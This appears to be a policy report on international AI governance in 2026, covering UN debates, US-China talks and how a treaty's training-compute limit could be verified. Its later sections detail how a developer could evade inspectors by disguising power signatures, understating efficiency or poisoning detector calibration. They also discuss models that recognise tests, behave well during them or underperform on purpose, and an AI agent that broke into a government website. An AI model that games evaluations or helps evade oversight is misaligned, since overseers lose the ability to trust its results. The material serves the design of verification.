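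Støre compared the proposed oversight body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the power to convene states is much weaker than the power to stop a training run. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). Its request for mandatory tests is also addressed to companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory.

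The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the foreign ministers of Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

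None of the leading developers' home states signed, so the signatories can't carry out their main request. They have some leverage through the European market and the Dutch company ASML, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, the other countries that matter most to the chip supply, did not sign either.

The signatories have good reason to want oversight. On 23 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Indian Express).

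### The Security Council meeting and the American refusal

President Trump responded to the call the next day in his speech to the UN General Assembly, where he rejected global control of AI and compared warnings about the technology to warnings about climate change, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

On 23 September, France used its Security Council presidency to hold a meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

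Some frontier AI developers have asked for international rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and systems for reporting incidents quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models.

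Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, a government could agree to report incidents and then decide that an embarrassing AI escape didn't count.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and wanted each country to make its own laws. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted states to decide on controls at the national level, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

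China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported more cooperation but spent much of his speech on unequal access. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he criticised "certain major Powers" for using monopoly to keep their technological lead. He said that technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight.

Although Britain and France were absent from the Nordic call, the French foreign minister called for an international framework, and his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

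The meeting exposed a problem with copying the IAEA. The agency can refer a serious violation to the Security Council, but it can't force the Council to act, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. An AI agency that relied on the Council could threaten a developer in Canada, but the United States or China could veto action against its own developers. Penalties that members apply through their own trade laws avoid this problem, which is a strong point in favour of both certification designs.

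### A one-year target for the next secretary-general

At an AI safety conference in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year". He said it should be "globally inclusive and principles-based", with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

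Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to meet the target. As first steps, he suggested common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

A year seems far too short to negotiate a treaty that would let someone halt a training run in California or Shanghai, though it might be enough for a statement of principles, especially one that left the hard decisions for later.

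China has also proposed a body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had contributors from Alibaba and Tencent, recommends a global system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, co-led the programme behind it and also helped write the jurisdictional certification proposal with Trager. Some experts therefore already work with both sides, but the report's criticism of export controls suggests that Beijing would distrust a treaty that relied on withholding chips.

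### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to hold bilateral talks with China. After a summit in Washington that ended on 26 September, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

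Trump made clear that this was not a step towards shared control. He thought the United States was leading China by at least a year, and told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also suspected that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind.

The United States and China had begun their AI dialogue by 11 November. Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sharing a testing method would not give either country's officials access to the other's models.

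On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control.

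Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The incident channel could be useful very soon. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and entered an American power company's network, Beijing could warn Washington that the intrusion was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack. But neither government has promised to let the other check what its developers are training. The agreement about military decisions limits how armed forces use AI but puts no duty on a company like Tarn.

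### Whether a treaty is worth the wait

Critics of a treaty object first to the delay. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He would rather enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for company heads or fines in the billions.

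Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes might take years or decades to build. Trager and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that governments agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, before settling the detailed standards. They also suggest that a small group could start without waiting for everyone.

Spielkamp is right that governments could do more with the laws they have. Prosecuting a company after its model broke into a hospital's computer systems would give every developer a reason to test more carefully. But those laws mostly apply only after a product is on sale or somebody has suffered harm, so they would not stop a dangerous training run in the United States or China.

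A treaty can leave out the states that matter most. If the 20 countries behind the Nordic call signed one, they could test models that companies wanted to sell to them, share what they learned about incidents and train inspectors, but they could not inspect the leading laboratories. Such a treaty might still be worth having, because an agency with trained staff and agreed procedures could expand quickly if a serious accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing. But its members might weaken the rules to attract the United States and still fail to persuade it to join.

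The best argument for a treaty is that rivals need assurance about each other. An American president who slowed down American developers would want to know that Chinese developers had slowed down too. British testing and the EU's AI Act can't supply that assurance, because neither lets anyone observe training inside China. It would require an agreement between the two governments, with inspections in both countries.

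This argument has little force while Washington believes that it is well ahead and can stay there. Ikenberry would advise a country in that position to write lasting rules while its lead is large, but Trump draws the opposite conclusion. He might reconsider if the gap narrowed or an escaped model did serious damage. By then, though, China might need American chips less and so have less reason to accept oversight in exchange for them.

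Narrow agreements are more realistic for now than a broad treaty. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons resembles the chemical weapons treaty in that no developer would have to give up a product it wanted to sell. It could establish common tests and reporting rules that a broader treaty could later use, but it would not limit how capable a model Tarn could train.

### An inspectorate or a joint laboratory first

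Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review include both a joint laboratory and an inspectorate. Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium.

Supporters often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. A laboratory is easier to sell to voters than an inspectorate, because it offers jobs and discoveries as well as restrictions. It would also employ people who know how to train frontier models, whom an inspectorate will need.

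But the name covers very different plans. Some people want a public competitor to the private companies, others want a testing institute or more computing power for Europe, and a few want one project to replace all the others. Only the last plan would restrain Tarn directly, and it would require Tarn and its rivals to stop their own frontier training. If they didn't, the new laboratory would become another competitor, probably some distance behind.

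Supporters of starting with an inspectorate argue that governments lack enforcement and political will more than they lack research. They want countries to agree on a few clear prohibitions, then create an agency to check compliance, and settle the technical details later. The ozone treaties developed roughly in this order. Governments signed a general convention in 1985 and agreed on the first limits for particular chemicals two years later. Nuclear oversight fits this order less well, since the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

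The case for starting with an inspectorate is stronger if the laboratory is meant to have a monopoly. Bilge's limit of 10²³ FLOP could not be enforced if nobody could detect a company that exceeded it. A modest joint project such as Belfield's pilot, which leaves private companies free to continue, could start alongside the inspectorate and train some of its staff.

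## Checking a training limit at a developer's data centres

Suppose governments agree on a treaty that forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. Tarn wants to exceed the limit secretly. Its chances of succeeding depend partly on how many chips and how much electricity the run would need.

### How big a hidden run would be

A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100, would perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second if training achieved 40% of the peak.

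1. One chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day.
2. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹), or about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. To finish in 100 days, Tarn needs about 29,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the server around them, the chips draw about 40 megawatts.

That is about a twentieth of the power the city of San Diego uses, but it is a small amount for a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, which Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946. The hidden run would use roughly 4% of either site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would reach the computing power of 1.4 million H100s. A training run using all the chips at a site of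 that size would pass the limit in about two days.

With newer chips, the run would take up even less of the site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at 1.62 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip. At 40% use, Tarn would need about 12,900 chips, or 179 racks. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, the total is 23 megawatts, or 2% of New Carlisle's power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a run of fixed size gets easier to hide at the largest sites every year.

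### A secret site or a declared one

Tarn could build a secret data centre or hide the run among the licensed work at a site that inspectors already know about.

A secret site of 20 to 40 megawatts would be hard to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 kilowatts the whole facility fits in a shipping container.

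These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined builder might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes Tarn's 29,000. Tarn could also spread the work over 400 days, which would require only about 7,200 H100s and 10 megawatts, at the limit of what satellites can detect. It would still have to buy the chips, connect the power and hire staff without leaving evidence.

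At a declared site, Tarn already has all of these. It would only have to misdescribe a few per cent of what the site does, so hiding the run there is probably easier. Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about secret sites because they assume that inspectors at declared ones will have permanent access and several independent methods for monitoring the chips. Many of those methods do not work reliably yet.

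Tarn could also hide a breach more easily if its home state helped. Acting alone, it would have to deceive its own government, its electricity supplier and perhaps its landlord. With the government's help, it would have to deceive only foreigners, who may depend on that government for power records and permission to fly over the site.

### What inspectors could use, and how soon

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long various checks would take to set up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares six largely independent kinds of check. The table uses the first paper's estimates except in the last row, which follows the RAND report.

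| Check | What it could reveal | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Missing chips | Under a year |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Under a year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Chips removed or swapped at a declared site | Under a year |
| Network limits | Groups of chips connected well enough to train together | Existing technology with minor changes |
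| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | Two to four years |
| Secure monitor beside each chip | What the chip computes | One to two years to develop, about a year to install |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False descriptions of that work | Depends on a computing centre that all sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Ready now |

### Finding and counting the chips

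A registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but existing chips are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tarn's run would need less than 3% of that million.

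Satellite images and electricity records can reveal undeclared sites, even in countries that refuse inspectors. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. But these estimates are too rough to expose a run inside a declared site. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle might have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, a range too wide to reveal an extra 40.

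On-site inspectors can count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such inspections as "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore keep declared sites under some form of continuous monitoring.

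None of these checks would catch Tarn if it broke the limit using declared chips. The registry would be correct and the count would match, while 29,000 of the chips ran a job that Tarn had misdescribed. Managed access, which lets a chemical plant cover unrelated equipment, would not help the inspectors either, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing.

### Reading the power supply

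Training produces a distinctive pattern in a data centre's electricity use. In each step, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power demand rises and falls about once a second. Demand is more irregular during inference, when the chips serve a model to customers.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter outside the operator's control could pick out this rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises they then tried, only greatly varying the amount of work in each step worked well. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring caught 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation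 needed to reach the same result by 93%.

In the simulations, one large job drew 90% of the AI power passing through the meter. Even in the tests that mixed in other work, its share never fell below 20%. Tarn's 40-megawatt job would draw about 4% of the power at a gigawatt site, and licensed training runs nearby would produce their own rhythms in the power readings. Inspectors would need separate meters for each hall or row of racks, where Tarn's job would stand out. Tarn might also install batteries that smooth out the demand, which data centres sometimes do for the sake of the grid, so the meters would have to sit between the batteries and the chips.

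Sensors on individual chips give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. A classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. Four methods of disguising training slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The method that was hardest to detect mixed small updates to a model with ordinary inference. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of those samples, depending on the model, and at least 98% with an added rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update.

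A classifier of this kind may miss a disguise that its designers did not think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the GPU's supply current during the work that an operator had declared, and raised an alarm whenever the current differed from that record. On one H200, the method detected all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

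The detector failed badly when the recordings used to set its alarm level were wrong. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings made it miss a hidden training run entirely. It raised no extra false alarms that would have alerted inspectors to the problem, and it still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips were doing during the recordings.

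### How much a power meter cannot rule out

Inspectors would have difficulty working out how much computation a site has done from its total electricity consumption, because the energy used per operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Suppose Tarn declares 100 units of work, and inspectors know only that a unit costs between 0.8 and 1.2 joules. They have to accept any reading up to 120 joules. If Tarn does the work for 80 joules, it has 40 left over, and if hidden work costs 0.5 joules a unit, it can do 80 hidden units without raising suspicion. The general formula is:

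hidden work = declared work × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ cost of hidden work

Tarn can gain a little more by saving energy on fans and idle chips, but the hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. The 116% figure is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to avoid detection did hide at least 41%. With all the extra restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

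For a very large site, 5.9% is still too much. At peak speed, 1.4 million H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. If the same percentage applied, inspectors could not rule out 7 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, seven times the treaty's limit. Inspectors can use a meter to narrow down what Tarn might be doing, but they could not enforce this limit with a meter alone.

### Limiting the network and questioning the chips

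Inspectors could also restrict which chips can work together. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still serve customers, because even 100,000 words of text a second come to only about five megabits. Training across groups normally requires sending far more data, since the chips must keep exchanging updates to the whole model.

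The advantage of this check is that it needs no access to Tarn's code. But it would hamper services that handle images or video, and licensed training would need an exemption. Training methods also need less communication than they used to. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports training across separate locations at about the same speed as in one place, while a conventional method became more than ten times slower.

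The limit on connection speed would have to be very tight. In Rahman's model, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over groups of chips, each equivalent to 16 H100s, would need about $31 million of hardware with connections of 100 megabits a second, but $2.8 billion with connections of 10 megabits a second. Inspectors could impose such a limit inside a monitored data centre, though nobody could impose it on ordinary internet connections.

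The most direct check would be to have the chips report what they are computing. Chips already report their power use and temperature, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software reads these figures and could forge them or replay old ones. A trustworthy report needs hardware that the operator cannot alter.

Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed box that would hold the AI chip and a small security processor, and would destroy the chip if anyone opened the box. The processor could log the chip's activity or limit which other chips it communicates with. It would sign its reports with a secret digital key to prove where they came from. If Tarn extracted the key, it could sign false reports from anywhere.

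Governments would also have to trust whoever made the box. China and the United States would each suspect a backdoor in a box designed by a company from the other country. Both would need to examine the design and then confirm that the finished hardware matched it, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### Re-running samples of Tarn's work

Tarn could be required to log every job, with its code, its data and copies of the model saved during the job. Inspectors would pick an hour at random, load the copy from the start of that hour, repeat the computation and compare the result with the next copy. They would work in a computing centre that all sides trusted not to leak the code.

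*Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that a correct computation may not match exactly when it is re-run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, and AI chips do not always add in the same order. Inspectors would have to either reproduce the rounding or allow a small difference that Tarn might exploit.

Inspectors also need to know that the finished model came from the run they checked. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a signed record of training that contains a short digital fingerprint of the model. If the final model's fingerprint does not appear in the record, the check fails. This would expose a swapped model, but it can't rule out other training runs.

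To rule out the hidden training run at a site with 1.4 million H100s, inspectors would have to account for about 98% of the chip time. The site has 140 million chip-days in 100 days, and the run needs 2.9 million of them.

If Tarn covered the hidden run with invented jobs, enough random checks would probably find one. Tarn would do better to log only real jobs and understate how efficiently it ran them. If it reached 40% of peak speed but claimed 39%, it would free 2.5% of the chip time, which is enough for the hidden run. Every logged job would still pass a re-run.

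To catch this, inspectors would need to know how fast each job should have run on Tarn's own hardware. A small trusted centre cannot easily measure that for a job using tens of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### The people who would know

Tarn's staff might know about the run even if no instrument detected it. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and look for contradictions, and governments could offer protection to anyone who reported a violation. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple and well tested elsewhere, but not certain to work, because success depends heavily on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

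The more people who know about a secret run, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 50 people knew and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. With only ten people, it falls to 18%. A secret data centre would involve builders, electricians and suppliers as well as engineers. At a declared site, fewer people might know, because Tarn could tell most of the staff that the job had a licence. A public list of licensed runs, with their dates and sizes, would let an engineer notice that the job was missing.

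Of these checks, whistleblowing depends least on new technology, so an inspectorate could start with it while testing sensors. In the longer run, the inspectorate would need several checks that fail in different ways. A developer might use a battery to hide its power use from a meter, but the battery would not stop a worried engineer from reporting a violation or speed up a network that was too slow for training.

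### What a compute limit misses

Even a perfectly enforced limit would leave Tarn several ways to build a more capable model.

Better algorithms are the most serious problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. After two years at the slower rate, Tarn could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 3,200 H100s in 100 days. At the faster rate, it would need only eight. Even at the slower rate, the limit would need frequent cuts, and eventually the hardware needed would be too common to track.

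Tarn could also spread its training over many sites, each too small to report. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP across thousands of small sites would require about $3.8 billion of hardware. The model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in one place with a fifth of the computation. This would be a poor choice for a company with any alternative, but a government might still do it. Rahman finds chip tracking and whistleblowers much more useful against such distributed training than monitoring internet traffic, and recommends that registration rules also count a cluster's memory.

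If the treaty limits only the computation in each run, Tarn could get around the limit by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stopping, and continuing from the saved copy a month later as a "new" run. The treaty should instead count all the computation that went into a model, including any earlier models it was built from.

Even then, it would have to decide how to count distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities with much less training, because most of the computation went into training the larger model. If the treaty ignored that computation, Tarn could stay far below the limit by training on the answers of a competitor's model.

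Computation after training can also make up for a smaller model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold it examined covers training and none creates duties for inference. It cites the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can adapt a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a model it has already trained, or spend unusually large amounts of computation on each answer.

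A training limit also does not restrict what Tarn does with a finished model. Tarn might keep a licensed model to itself and run thousands of copies to search for better algorithms. The power readings would look like those from permitted inference, but the work could help Tarn build a much more capable successor with less computation. A licence would have to cover internal use as well as release, and require separate records of how many copies Tarn runs and what they work on.

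### When a model recognises a test

Because computation is only a rough guide, a licence would probably also depend on tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Inspectors would first have to confirm that they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running it in a protected part of the chip that can check whether its weights match those Tarn uses elsewhere.

Tests of behaviour are much less informative if the model can recognise them. If 20 of 100 models would behave dangerously in ordinary use, a test that catches nine in ten of these would stop 18, and only two of the 82 models that passed would be dangerous. But if the dangerous models recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave well until it is over, the test would catch only about two of them. Inspectors would then learn almost nothing from a pass, because 18 of the 98 models that passed would be dangerous,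 nearly the same share as before the test.

A failed test would still be good evidence of danger. Tests of ability have the same problem, because a model that recognises one could deliberately do badly, or Tarn could train it to. Inspectors can make tests look more like ordinary work and examine records of what the model did when it had no reason to suspect a test. Those records would come from Tarn, so inspectors would need a way to check that Tarn had not removed the worst cases.

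## What joint oversight costs a developer, and what could make it accept

Tests and inspections take time, which is probably the largest cost of oversight for a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, a 30-day review before release would cost about $550 million in sales, almost as much as the company's operating loss for the quarter.

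A developer would still have to pay for computing during a review. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. If it spreads the $70 billion evenly over the year, about $5.8 billion falls due during a 30-day review. The company usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026). It therefore could not cut its costs much if a review overran.

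The 10% is an assumption and may be too high. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve that quarter and bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices. A company short of chips can't serve many extra customers, however good its new model is.

With three major releases a year, the reviews would cost about $1.7 billion, or 2.4% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A developer could afford that if its competitors had to wait too.

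### Rivals outside the regime

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in November that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models (reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A month's delay could therefore use up a third of a three-month lead. Progress is also speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

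How much time Tarn loses to a rival outside the regime depends on what it can do during each review. If it can keep training its next model, every model reaches customers a month late, but the rival still gains only one month in total. If Tarn must also wait before using a new model to help build the next one, the delays can add up across generations.

Some of those rivals publish their models' weights, which no government can recall. If an open-weight model matches Tarn's within a year, the review has delayed the danger by a year at most, and Tarn has borne the losses from that delay.

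The rules that Anthropic proposed for the United States would leave out some developers that publish model weights. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial limits protect start-ups, but a frugal developer could publish the weights of a very capable model without reaching either one. A joint regime would do better to drop these limits for anyone who publishes weights.

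### Secrets and the people who see them

In September, Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to what its employees have, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic can afford the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that it is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work. It is harder to put a dollar figure on exposing secrets. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

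If a developer withholds information from an evaluator that it chose and pays, it will be even warier of officials from a state that wants its own frontier developer. A French or Japanese inspector who learned how Tarn trains its models would still know it after returning home. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar fear by letting each member reject individual inspectors from a list. An AI treaty could copy this rule but limit rejections so that Tarn's home state could not refuse everyone.

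Inspectors' equipment is also a security risk. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their weights harder to steal. A permanent connection for foreign inspectors would partly undo that isolation. The inspectors could work inside the isolated site instead, but this would be slower.

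### What the companies said about slowing down, and what they did

In 2026 leading developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed embedded evaluators, then common limits among developers in democracies, and finally an agreement that included China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a post quoted by Business Today, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'."

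OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In November it proposed that developers show they have enough safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

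Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would be a much greater sacrifice than the 30-day review.

The voluntary steps were harder to verify, and Anthropic probably gave up less by taking them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the delay ends. Smaller-scale research continued, and new models came out ten days after the September essay and ten days before the company's stock market debut. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. But an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced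 some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The statements still show what developers might accept. Anthropic had said earlier in the year that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If all of them hold that position, each would rather slow down together than race, and inspections could remove its main fear, that the others will cheat.

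Inspections would not be enough if a rival would keep racing even after it knew that everyone else had stopped, because they would only confirm that the leader was losing ground. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes this case, in which the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to catch up. In the model, this ends if the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

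China may be such a rival, and Meta may be another. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the September call. He argued that developers already have good reason to fix their models, because customers will not buy dangerous ones.

### When slowing down together breaks the law

Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow development, even if they want to. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause in developing new models looks a lot like such an agreement.

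*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares the legal risks of several versions of a pause. If each developer decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test can still halt another company's work. A formal pact is the riskiest because the features that would make it effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

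A court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. But Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Felstead's less favourable reading seems safer for a company to rely on, since a developer that loses in court could owe three times the damage it caused.

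Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit against the companies behind them. They sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide, arguing that an illegal deal to slow development would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). They will have to show that public statements of support amounted to an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced their delays separately, which is also the legally cautious approach.

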